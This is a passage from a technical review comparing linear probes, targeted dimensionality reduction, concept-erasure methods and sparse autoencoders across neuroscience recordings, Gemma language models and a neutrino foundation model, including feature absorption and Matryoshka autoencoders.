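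The neurons encode choice in the same way in every row of the table. If a probe's direction differs between two layers or two recordings, the cause may be a difference in noise rather than in encoding.

### Turning weights back into patterns

In the noiseless case, the second neuron gets the larger weight although it carries no choice signal. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warned in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013) that researchers often read such weights as a map of where the brain processes something. In one of their examples, two conditions differ only in the first of two measurement channels, yet the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Using both channels raises the correlation with the condition from 0.83 to 0.92, so the large weight is correct for prediction but misleading if read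 as a map of where the conditions differ.

For a single probe, they recover the encoding pattern by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix:

a ∝ Σw

This conversion gives (1, 0) for every row of the table. Haufe and colleagues tested it on 100 simulated data sets with 64 channels, in which an unrelated signal was six times as strong as the one of interest. Most of the weight vectors showed a patch of activity where only the unrelated signal was present, while the converted patterns matched the true ones well. Making the weights sparse doesn't solve the problem, because it may be possible to read out a signal from only a few channels even when it spreads over many.

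For a least-squares probe, the converted pattern is proportional to each unit's covariance with the label, so a researcher could calculate it without training a probe. The probe is still useful because its held-out accuracy indicates whether the signal is strong enough to make the pattern worth interpreting.

A difference-of-means probe uses this pattern directly. Researchers average the activations over the examples with the property and over those without it, then subtract:

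w = μ₊ − μ₋

If the label takes the values +1 and −1 and is uncorrelated with everything else, the two averages are a and −a, and their difference is 2a. The difference of means is therefore closer to TDR than an ordinary probe is. It predicts less well when other signals overlap with the pattern. In the two-neuron example without noise, it reads out c + 0.8k and predicts 61% of the choice variance, while the least-squares probe predicts all of it. At a noise variance of 10, the two predict almost equally well.

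### One label at a time

TDR fits all its variables in one regression, whereas researchers usually train a probe on a single label, so the probe can pick up anything correlated with that label.

Suppose a population encodes only colour, without noise, so that the two neurons fire at 0.8k and 0.6k. If choice and colour agree on 90% of trials, a probe trained to predict choice will be 90% accurate, even though the neurons carry no separate choice signal. Testing on held-out trials won't reveal that the probe is relying on colour, because choice and colour agree just as often there.

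To separate choice from colour, researchers can select examples in which the two labels agree half the time, or regress the activations on both labels, which is the first step of targeted dimensionality reduction (TDR). Training least-squares probes for both labels at the same time would give the same choice probe as training it alone, because each probe's weights depend only on the activations and its own label.

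Correlated labels also weaken the link between TDR and the difference of means. If the neurons have the patterns (1, 0) for choice and (0.8, 0.6) for colour, and the two variables have a correlation of 0.8, the difference of means for choice is proportional to (1.64, 0.48). Its readout is 1.64c + 1.6k, which depends almost as much on colour as on choice. The least-squares probe still recovers choice exactly in this noiseless population, because it uses the second neuron to subtract colour.

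Haufe and colleagues point out that data analysis cannot show whether two brain processes are correlated because of how the brain is organized or because the experimenter presented two stimuli together.

### Removing directions one after another

A probe does not orthogonalize anything. The nearest counterpart of that step is a procedure for deleting a property from a network's activations. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed it to remove information such as gender, so that a later classifier could not base its decisions on it. It has three steps:

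1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the part of every activation vector that lies along the probe's weights.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does better than guessing.

Each new probe is perpendicular to all earlier ones. TDR also produces perpendicular axes, but for different variables, while this procedure produces many directions for the same variable.

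The researchers applied it to word embeddings, vectors that represent words. They labelled 7,500 words each as male-biased, female-biased and neutral. At first, a linear classifier distinguished the two gendered groups perfectly, as expected, because the labels came from each word's position along the direction from "she" to "he". After 35 rounds, accuracy fell to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy, so the procedure had removed only the gender information that a linear probe can detect.

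Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions carry gender information. The two-neuron example suggests a different reading, because two successive probes can predict choice there even though choice has only one pattern. Without noise, the first choice probe lies along (0.6, −0.8). Removing that direction leaves activity only along (0.8, 0.6), where it equals 0.8c + k, and a second probe can still predict 39% of the choice variance from it. Removing this second direction as well deletes all the activity, including the colour signal.

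Removing the encoding direction (1, 0) works better because it leaves only the second neuron's 0.6k, which contains no choice signal but still carries colour. TDR does the same when choice comes first. In general, removing the encoding direction makes Cov[h, y] zero, along with the weights of any least-squares probe.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this idea on the gender data. A single projection that removed the difference of means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds had. It also disturbed the rest of the embeddings less, since randomly chosen words kept more of their nearest neighbours, though the iterative procedure scored better on one standard test of bias. The number of rounds is therefore a poor measure of how many separate gender signals the embeddings contain, and there is no basis for treating each removed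 direction as one.

Merkley, Grover and colleagues (2024), in *Message-Relevant Dimension Reduction of Neural Populations*, applied nearly the same algorithm to neurons but kept the directions it removed. At each time point, they regressed the stimulus on the activity, removed the direction this gave, and repeated the regression on the remaining activity. They point out that an axis is uncorrelated with the stimulus only if it is perpendicular to the vector of covariances between the neurons and the stimulus. Most axes are not, so finding several that correlate with the stimulus is not evidence that the population encodes it in several ways.

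Their recordings also allow a direct comparison of methods that use labels and methods that don't. They deflected a mouse's whisker by various angles and recorded from the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, and the superior colliculus, a deeper region that also processes sensory signals. In the cortex, the first dimensions found by iterative regression, demixed PCA, and Aoi and Pillow's model-based TDR followed the stimulus about equally well. A small sparse autoencoder, which was not given the stimulus, produced weaker and noisier correlations.

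The gap was wider in the superior colliculus, where neurons have more varied roles. Iterative regression showed three peaks in its correlation with the stimulus. The first was the response to the deflection, and the other two probably reflected arousal and licking. The sparse autoencoder found little beyond the first peak. The comparison is biased towards iterative regression because that method maximises the correlation used as the score. The data also came from only one mouse. Still, the comparison shows that an unsupervised method can miss a signal that a regression finds easily, if the signal accounts for little of the activity to be reconstructed.

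### More latents than dimensions

SCA and sparse autoencoders both use a sparsity penalty but differ in how many directions they learn. Zimnik and colleagues used fewer factors than they had neurons, whereas Freeman and colleagues used 192 latents to describe 64 dimensions.

Having more latents than dimensions is reasonable if a network stores more properties than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Shi and colleagues discuss the smallest case, in which one dimension holds two properties. Let f₁ and f₂ be two properties that are rarely present and never negative, and let the activation be

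h = f₁ − f₂

As long as the two properties are not present together, ReLU(h) equals f₁ and ReLU(−h) equals f₂, so two latents recover both. No linear readout can recover both. If the properties are independent and equally variable, the best linear readout leaves half the variance of each unexplained. A single SCA factor would be positive for one property and negative for the other, so a researcher might mistake it for one signal with two directions.

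SCA can use one factor to describe a posture signal that rises on the right and falls on the left. A sparse autoencoder with ReLU needs two latents pointing in opposite directions, so this one signal may look like separate signals for right and left.

This kind of storage works only when few properties are present at once. Suppose three properties share two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is present, at strength 1, the projections onto the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are both present at strength 1, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both properties appear at half their true strength. The width a layer needs also depends on the decoder. According to Shi and colleagues, a linear map that can recover every permitted combination of properties needs a width that grows almost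 with the square of the number present at once. More elaborate methods that search for the sparsest explanation need a width roughly proportional to that number.

The latents' directions cannot all be perpendicular either, since a 64-dimensional space has room for only 64 mutually perpendicular directions. However evenly 192 directions are spread, the lines along at least two of them must meet at an angle of about 84 degrees or less. A standard sparse autoencoder has no counterpart to SCA's penalty on such overlaps, so on the reaching data it would be more likely than SCA to use separate latents for the outward and return reaches.

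In a sparse autoencoder, a latent's column in W_dec is the pattern it adds to the activations, much like the encoding directions in the earlier sections. Its row in W_enc determines how it is read out, much like a decoding direction. The column and row can point in different directions when latents overlap, so a researcher comparing a latent with a probe or TDR vector has to choose the right one.

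Sparsity in time and sparsity across inputs are similar criteria, because the L1 term in a sparse autoencoder, like the one in SCA, ignores the order of the rows in the table of activity. In the reaching study, each row was a moment in a trial, whereas for a language model it is usually a word or word fragment in its context, so the sparse autoencoder separates properties that occur in different places in the text. Both criteria are poorly suited to a signal that is nearly always present at some level, such as running speed in an active mouse.

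### Sparse autoencoders applied to the brain

Freeman and colleagues analysed a network trained on neural recordings, so their latents describe the brain only indirectly. They labelled the latents afterwards by mapping which moving stripe patterns each one responded to, out of 40 combinations of direction and flicker rate. The median latent responded to 40% of the combinations, compared with 90% for the transformer's original dimensions. Part of this difference comes from the method, which allows at most 20 of the 192 latents to be active at any moment. The maps were also based on the transformer's own predictions of the stimulus. It predicted direction and flicker rate correctly only about 45% of the time each, though the maps relied on high-confidence predictions.

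In 2025, Pouget, Bhagat and Molas-Medina presented *NLDisco* (neural latent discovery), a software pipeline that applies sparse autoencoders to neural recordings to find latents that correspond to particular behaviours or features of the environment. Their paper, *A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery*, reports that NLDisco recovered the true features of a synthetic data set. This check is necessary, but synthetic data usually satisfy the assumption that the underlying features are sparse, and nobody knows how well activity in a given brain area satisfies it.

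A Harvard group has applied a related method, DUNL, to several kinds of real recordings. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes DUNL as a convolutional sparse autoencoder that models a neuron's activity as a sum of short response shapes, each placed at the time of an event and scaled in size. Its sparse code consists of these times and sizes. DUNL separated the responses of dopamine neurons into one component for how striking a stimulus was and another for its value. It works on single neurons and single trials, whereas PCA and NMF capture only trends shared across the data.

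DUNL's components are shapes in time, whereas the latents of a language model are patterns across units. DUNL is closer to SCA in that both are meant to detect brief activity, but it can also divide a single neuron's response, which a pattern across neurons cannot do. *Sparse autoencoders for mechanistic insights on neural computation in naturalistic experiments* (Costa, Matias and colleagues, 2025) studies recordings of dopamine axons during natural behaviour, where no trial structure marks when events occur. Ba notes that a person still has to label the components that such methods extract, and asks whether those components are the true ones.

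## Detecting and steering labelled concepts in language models

When researchers have labelled examples of a concept, they can compare a linear probe and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) directly. They train the probe on the labels, then pick out the matching SAE latents using either the same labels or a written description of each latent. If the latents correspond to concepts the model uses, a classifier built from a few of them should be less likely to overfit than a probe with a weight for every unit. In 2025, three groups tested this idea on Google's Gemma 2 language models, using the public Gemma Scope collection of SAEs.

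### Do SAE latents improve a classifier?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence implies another. They recorded the model's activations at the last token (a word or word fragment) of each text. To build an SAE probe, they kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative training examples, then fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all applied to the activations without an SAE.

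The researchers scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. To imitate a researcher with several tools, they chose the method with the best AUC on validation examples and reported its AUC on separate test examples, both with and without SAE probes among the candidates. Choosing the best of many SAE probes by their test scores would have made SAEs look better than they were.

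| Condition | Range tested | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | up to 1,024 training examples | slightly lower average AUC |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | no average improvement |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | no average improvement |
| Shifted inputs | 8 tasks with altered test texts | often worse than logistic regression |

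With ample data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks. Average test performance still fell slightly, which can happen when a method does well on the validation examples by chance. For label noise and shifted inputs, validation performance was a poor predictor of test performance, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

The researchers tried SAEs with about 16,000 to one million latents, and the number made little difference to performance, which suggests that the SAEs were not simply too small. Performance improved when more latents were active on each input and when the probe used more of them. This fits poorly with the original argument that using only a few latents would be an advantage.

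The strength of the baseline also affected the result. An earlier study at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines still used only the last token, and when the researchers added a probe that learned which tokens to weight, the SAE share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared when the researchers looked for stronger baselines.

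SAEs had one notable success, on a standard data set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences on which it did not match the labels were ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models did not match 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. But logistic regression could also have revealed the problem, because many of the sentences it classified as ungrammatical, contrary to their labels, were mislabelled too.

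Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that probing is an imperfect measure of an SAE's value. Even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might improve a probe only slightly, because ordinary probes already work well. They also cite a study in which SAE probes, after several modifications, outperformed the baselines on safety-related data, though those baselines used only single tokens.

### Inputs unlike the training examples

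The argument for SAEs is most plausible when the test inputs differ from the training examples. An ordinary probe may rely on a correlation that no longer holds, whereas a latent for the concept itself should still work. One such task was to detect the phrase "living room" after training on English sentences. The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. It did not activate on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was right for the English examples but did not indicate this limit.

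Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant latents caused the drop in AUC on shifted inputs. They had a language model rank eight latents by relevance, then removed the least relevant. This raised the AUC on shifted inputs by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for a task on logical entailment. The drop was much larger than these gains, so the main problem was that even the relevant latents did not generalise.

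Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a concept with more practical importance, whether a user's request to a chatbot has a harmful purpose. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's refusal to help. Some harmless prompts included a harmful request but asked only for a harmless task such as a word count. The test set used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that did not appear in training.

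A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on both training and validation prompts, and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. The best single latent could not fit even the training set. A probe with about 20 latents fit the training set and did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but, contrary to the researchers' expectations, lost more accuracy than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones.

The training data explains part of the SAEs' deficit relative to the linear probe. The original SAEs had learned from general text rather than from the chatbot's own conversations. Training them further on conversations closed about half the gap, and training new SAEs entirely on conversations gave similar results.

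Some of the rest comes from information that the SAE discards. The researchers trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, without selecting latents. The AUC of these probes was only 0.0018 lower than that of probes on the raw activations for familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. After the additional training on conversations, the gap on unfamiliar prompts was still 0.039. Good reconstruction on average therefore did not guarantee that the SAE kept the information the probes needed for unfamiliar prompts.

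These results have several possible explanations. The model may represent harmful intent as a mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no single latent for it. Alternatively, the model may have a simple representation that the SAE fails to learn. The linear probe also benefited from the researchers' inspection of latents, during which they found that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected this and other accidental differences before training the probes. Otherwise, the linear probe might have relied on question marks and generalised less well. Smith and colleagues nevertheless gave SAE research a lower priority, while keeping SAEs for exploratory work.

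### Detecting a concept and producing it

Steering changes a model's output by altering its activations. The simplest method adds a multiple of a direction w to the activations h at each token:

h′ = h + αw

The number α sets the strength of the steering. If w represents baseball, the model should mention baseball more often, but too large an α damages the rest of its answer.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts at each of four sites (two layers in each of two Gemma models). Each concept came from an automatically written description of an SAE latent, and a language model wrote examples with and without the concept. Methods that needed training received 144 examples per concept.

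For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5. A rating of 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0, so an answer that included the concept but ignored the instruction scored 0.

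| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE, latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA | not applicable | 0.615 |

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction to both detect and steer a concept. LoRA changes a model's behaviour by training small additions to its weights. Prompting means asking a model to detect the concept or to include it in its answers.

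The SAE's low detection score largely reflects poor descriptions. Each concept came from a latent's description, so that latent should have detected the concept well if the description was accurate. Using the labels to choose a latent instead raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed 90% of the gap to the difference of means. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar error in the automatic description of a latent that detected places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989. The description mentioned only researchers and scientific authors.

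Yet the detection score of 0.917 is barely higher than the 0.914 achieved by a classifier that counted words and did not use the model's activations. Many of the concepts were evidently easy to recognise from vocabulary, partly because a language model had written the examples. High detection scores in this benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a method has found how the model represents a concept.

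The linear probe detected concepts about as well as the difference of means but steered less than half as well. This may be because the difference of means is close to an encoding direction, whereas a probe's weights form a decoding direction, and adding them can change the activations in ways the concept never does. Similarly, stimulating Langdon and Engel's recurrent network along a decoder's axis barely changed its choices.

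For the SAE, Wu and colleagues added the latent's decoder column, which is closer to an encoding direction, and the result fell between the two. Using labels to choose the latent did not help here, so the latent that best detects a concept may not be the one that best produces it. Even the difference of means scored 0.239 out of 2, far below prompting.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that these results underestimate SAEs. They used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users add tags such as "baseball". They measured how well each latent's activity predicted each tag, then removed latents with little estimated effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. On several of the site's forums, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, although prompting still did better.

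Jørgensen and Hansen's selection of tags explains part of the contrast. They could discard every tag that had no good latent, whereas Wu and colleagues started with a fixed concept and looked for a latent to produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen also compared their scores with LoRA results for other concepts. Prompting scored higher on their tags than on the original descriptions, possibly because the tags were simpler. The new result shows that some latents steer well when their labels are accurate, but not that an SAE will contain a good latent for a concept chosen in advance. The procedure also needs labelled data, which removes the SAE's advantage of working without labels.

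### Feature absorption

A latent can match its description on most inputs and still fail on particular ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a systematic form of this failure, which they discovered while studying how Gemma-2-2B represents the first letter of a word. First letters are a convenient test because every word's first letter is known and the model can output it.

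In one SAE, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S" and was active on most such words. It was inactive on the word "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. The researchers call this feature absorption, because the latent for a specific word has taken over part of the general concept.

As a reference, the researchers trained a linear probe on the model's activations to predict a word's first letter and tested it on held-out words. The probe correctly classified "short" as starting with S, so the information was in the activations and only latent 6510 had failed to detect it. Across the Gemma Scope SAEs, no set of first-letter latents matched the probe's overall accuracy.

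The probe's direction also showed that latent 1085 carried the missing information. The decoder column of latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with this direction, about one fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short", latent 1085 was about five times as active as latent 6510 usually was, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

A probe can find information that a model does not use, so the researchers also set one latent at a time to zero and measured how strongly the model still favoured the correct letter. For "short", latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed the part of its decoder column along the probe's direction before zeroing the latent, the effect disappeared. This shows that the model relied on the absorbed part to spell the word.

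### Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

The SAE's training objective causes this. Let the perpendicular unit vectors s and d be the directions for "starts with S" and for everything else about the word "short". If we ignore the meanings of other words that start with S, their activation is s, and the activation of "short" is s + d.

A researcher would want one latent to have the decoder column s and another to have d. Both would then be active at strength 1 on "short", so the reconstruction would be perfect and the L1 norm would be 2.

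With absorption, the second latent has the decoder column s + d, so it can reconstruct "short" without the first latent. The first latent still has the decoder column s, but its encoder row changes to s − d. The first latent's activation is then (s − d)·s = 1 on another S word and (s − d)·(s + d) = 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". The reconstruction is still perfect, but the L1 norm on "short" falls to 1.

Suppose "short" makes up 5% of the inputs and other S words make up 20%, the proportions in a toy model that Chanin and colleagues trained. The average L1 norm is then

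separate latents: 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.30

absorption: 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.25

The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so training favours absorption. More data would not correct this, because absorption gives a lower loss even on unlimited data. Chanin and colleagues prove the general case. If the specific and general features occur together with probability p₁₁, the general one occurs alone with probability p₁₀, and a fraction δ of the general direction has been absorbed, the average L1 norm is

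p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

Every increase in δ lowers this value as long as p₁₁ is greater than zero.

The proof allows decoder columns of any length. Many SAEs fix the length at one, so the column s + d would have to be shortened and its latent would need an activation of 1.41. The average norm would then be 0.27, still below 0.30. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but absorption frees one of its k active latents to represent something else. Sparse component analysis penalizes overlapping patterns, which would discourage absorption because s and s + d are only 45 degrees apart.

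Absorption can occur even when one feature does not always accompany the other. In another toy model, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The latent for the general feature stayed active when both features were present, but its activation fell from 1.00 to 0.67.

To measure absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the latents for the letter. They counted a case only if one other latent affected the model's answer much more than the rest did and its direction aligned at least slightly with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words that the probe correctly assigned to the letter. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones.

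These rates are probably too low, because the strict criteria exclude cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction. The measure also does not work after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later position in the text. The letter task is an extreme case, since every word has exactly one first letter and so always occurs with the same general feature.

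Absorption could contribute to the poor detection of harmful intent if latents for particular kinds of harm fire in place of the general latent on some examples, but nobody has shown that this happens. Absorption also cannot explain the information lost in the SAE's reconstruction, because it can occur even when the reconstruction is perfect.

### Feature splitting and Matryoshka autoencoders

In feature splitting, several specific latents replace a general one. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". They detected such cases by building classifiers from one latent, then two, and so on, and checking whether each added latent clearly improved accuracy. Splitting is often harmless, because a researcher can combine the two latents to recover every word that starts with the letter. Absorption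 is harder to correct, because the cases that the general latent misses may be spread over many latents for individual words.

Both problems make it difficult to choose the number of latents. A small SAE may have a latent for punctuation, while a larger one has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed an SAE to keep both levels. They named it after Russian nesting dolls because it contains smaller SAEs inside larger ones. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activations alone, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The training loss adds up the five reconstruction errors:

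loss = ‖h − ĥ₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖h − ĥ₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ₆₅₅₃₆‖²

where each ĥ uses only the number of latents shown. A separate rule limits how many latents are active.

In the "short" example, suppose the "starts with S" latent belongs to the smallest group and the "short" latent does not. If the first latent is active on "short", the small group reconstructs s and leaves an error of ‖d‖² = 1. If absorption has made it inactive, the small group reconstructs nothing and the error is ‖s + d‖² = 2. Absorption therefore increases the small group's error, which can outweigh the benefit of having fewer active latents. This discourages absorption only if the general latent is in an earlier group than the specific one.

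With an average of 40 active latents per token, Matryoshka SAEs had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard design called BatchTopK. They used an average of one latent per letter, compared with three for BatchTopK. They explained 70% of the variance, compared with BatchTopK's 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. They also did better than BatchTopK on 35 classification tasks when the classifier could use only the best latent.

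The large reduction in absorption has not led to an equally clear improvement in probing. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs, including Matryoshka, using 16 latents per classifier. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Absorption therefore seems unlikely to be the main reason SAE probes lag behind, though a classifier with 16 latents may already recover some of what a single latent misses.

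Matryoshka training leaves other problems unsolved. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that it does not guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found weak probing performance even on artificial data built to satisfy the assumptions behind SAEs.

### Comparisons from 2026

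Later work has not overturned the detection results, but in one case the two methods were nearly equal. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested probes for laughter, emotion and accent in a model that produces speech. From layer 8 onwards, probes on the SAE's latents closely matched probes on the raw activations. The raw probes already had an AUC above 0.99 in those layers, so the SAE probes could hardly have done better. Some accents also came from a single speaker, so a probe could identify the voice instead of the accent.

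Two studies returned to the 113 classification tasks with new methods. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) changed the training objective to preserve what linear readouts can recover from the activations. In a matched pair of SAEs trained on a small language model, the change did not improve classifiers that used one, two or five latents. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) introduced ConSDL, a method for learning sparse dictionaries that gives more consistent results across training runs. Its probing scores were close to those of the strongest SAEs, but this comparison covered only sparse dictionaries, so it does not show that any of them can match an ordinary probe.

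Scores based on a few selected latents also need a control for the number of latents available. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with important parts fixed at random values still did well on such tests. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A latent that detects sentiment well may therefore be a useful classifier without revealing much about how the model represents sentiment.

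*Position* defends SAEs more broadly, arguing that detecting and steering known concepts is the wrong test. In those tasks the researcher supplies the concept, whereas SAEs may be most useful for finding concepts nobody has thought of. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that SAEs are useless, and it is compatible with probes being better whenever labels exist. But absorption remains a problem. Chanin and colleagues could tell that the "starts with S" latent was missing words because they had labels and a probe to compare it with. A newly discovered concept has no such reference at first, so a researcher could easily overlook the cases its latent misses.

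## Searching a network for properties nobody has labelled

In motor cortex, sparse component analysis separated posture signals from execution signals without labels, whereas a supervised method with incomplete labels could not separate them. Supporters of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) hope for the same advantage in artificial networks.

### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

Detection and steering start from a known concept. In discovery, as Peng, Movva and colleagues describe it in *Position*, the researcher supplies only a question, such as which headlines attract the most readers, and the method returns concepts. The answer may be a familiar concept such as surprise, but it counts as unknown because the researcher could not have named it as the answer beforehand.

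Peng and colleagues' main example is a procedure for generating hypotheses. Researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of headlines and select the latents that best predict readership. A language model then names each latent by comparing headlines that activate it strongly with those that activate it weakly. The procedure requires labels for the outcome but not for the concepts. Peng and colleagues report that it produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of short phrases or prompting a language model, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

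They also argue that an unreliable latent does less harm when used to discover concepts than when used to detect them. Once researchers have used a latent to find a concept, they can annotate the texts for that concept and test it without the latent, which should reveal if the latent was misnamed.

This check catches false discoveries but doesn't reveal properties that were missed. Suppose a latent responds to headlines phrased as questions, and the language model names it "headlines about health". The annotations will show that health doesn't predict readership, but nobody will test whether question phrasing does. Discovery therefore depends on the property having a latent and on that latent being named correctly. An SAE is also worth using only if it finds properties that simpler unsupervised methods would miss.

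### Three methods on one neutrino model

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) applied PCA, linear probes and an SAE to the same activations from PolarBERT. This transformer was trained on simulated data from IceCube, an array of light sensors in the Antarctic ice. PolarBERT summarises the light pulses from each event in a vector of 256 numbers. A small network called the direction head uses this vector to estimate where the neutrino came from. The simulation supplies the true direction, so the researchers knew the angular error of every estimate.

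Their SAE had 1,024 latents, with about 16 active on each event, and captured 99.4% of the variance. To interpret the latents, the researchers ranked them by how well each separated clean events from events dominated by auxiliary pulses, which the detector records only in part and which are more often noise.

With 1,024 latents, a test with a false-positive rate of 1% would pass about ten by chance. The researchers therefore set three criteria in advance:

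1. **Association:** the latent must separate the two kinds of event with an AUC of at least 0.75. The researchers then measured the AUC again on new events, without changing their choice of latent.
2. **Selectivity:** the latent must still separate them when the events compared have similar pulse counts, total charge (a measure of brightness), numbers of non-auxiliary pulses and true directions.
3. **Causal relevance:** setting the latent to zero must change the output of a particular head, and by clearly more than zeroing other latents that are active about equally often.

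A latent that met the first two criteria counted as validated, and one that met all three counted as causal for that head. The researchers trained three more SAEs from different random starting points and repeated the analysis.

Latent 640, which responds to bright, clean events, passed the first two tests. Similar latents appeared in all four SAEs and passed in three. The evidence for latent 195, which responds to auxiliary-dominated events, is weaker because only the original SAE had an auxiliary latent that passed. The researchers also could not match events on the number of non-auxiliary pulses, since that number almost determines the kind of event.

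PCA's tenth component has a similar structure and combines quality and brightness. The table gives the AUC on new events and, in brackets, the lowest AUC after matching.

| Events to detect | Tenth principal component | SAE latent |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.846 (0.727) | 0.911 (0.787), latent 640 |
| Auxiliary-dominated | 0.847 (0.845) | 0.840 (0.854), latent 195 |
| High total charge | 0.848 (0.750) | 0.532 (0.516), latent 973 |

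Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that the structure comes from PolarBERT rather than from either method. That is plausible, but noisy events in this sample also tend to be dim, so the agreement does not show that the model represents quality and brightness as one property. An investigator without labels would also have had no obvious reason to choose the tenth component, or latent 640 out of 1,024.

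### A latent with a misleading name

Latent 973 is easy to misname. Its average activation rises almost steadily with total charge, so a researcher who plotted the averages would call it a brightness latent, yet it barely distinguishes bright events from dim ones. This can happen when a latent's activation varies a lot between events. For example, if activation averages 1.0 on dim events and 1.1 on bright ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, the averages differ reliably in a large sample but the AUC is only about 0.53. In one test set, the event that activated latent 973 most strongly was not bright by the researchers' definition.

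The direction head nevertheless depended heavily on this latent. Zeroing it increased the angular error by 11 to 15 degrees on clean events, and raising it above its natural value also made the estimates worse. Zeroing latent 640 changed the error by only 0.03 degrees, about as much as zeroing unrelated latents did, so the latents with valid names were nearly irrelevant to the model's main task.

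The latents did matter to a second head, which the researchers trained to predict the angular error from the same 256 numbers. Zeroing latent 640 raised the predicted error by about a third, as expected if the head predicts smaller errors for bright, clean events. Whether a latent has a causal effect therefore depends on which head uses it.

### What each method found alone

A linear probe on PolarBERT's activations distinguished the quarter of events with the largest angular errors from the quarter with the smallest, with an AUC of 0.925. A classifier given five simple measurements, including pulse count and total charge, reached 0.787, so the activations contained useful information beyond these measurements. No single latent passed the validation tests for angular error.

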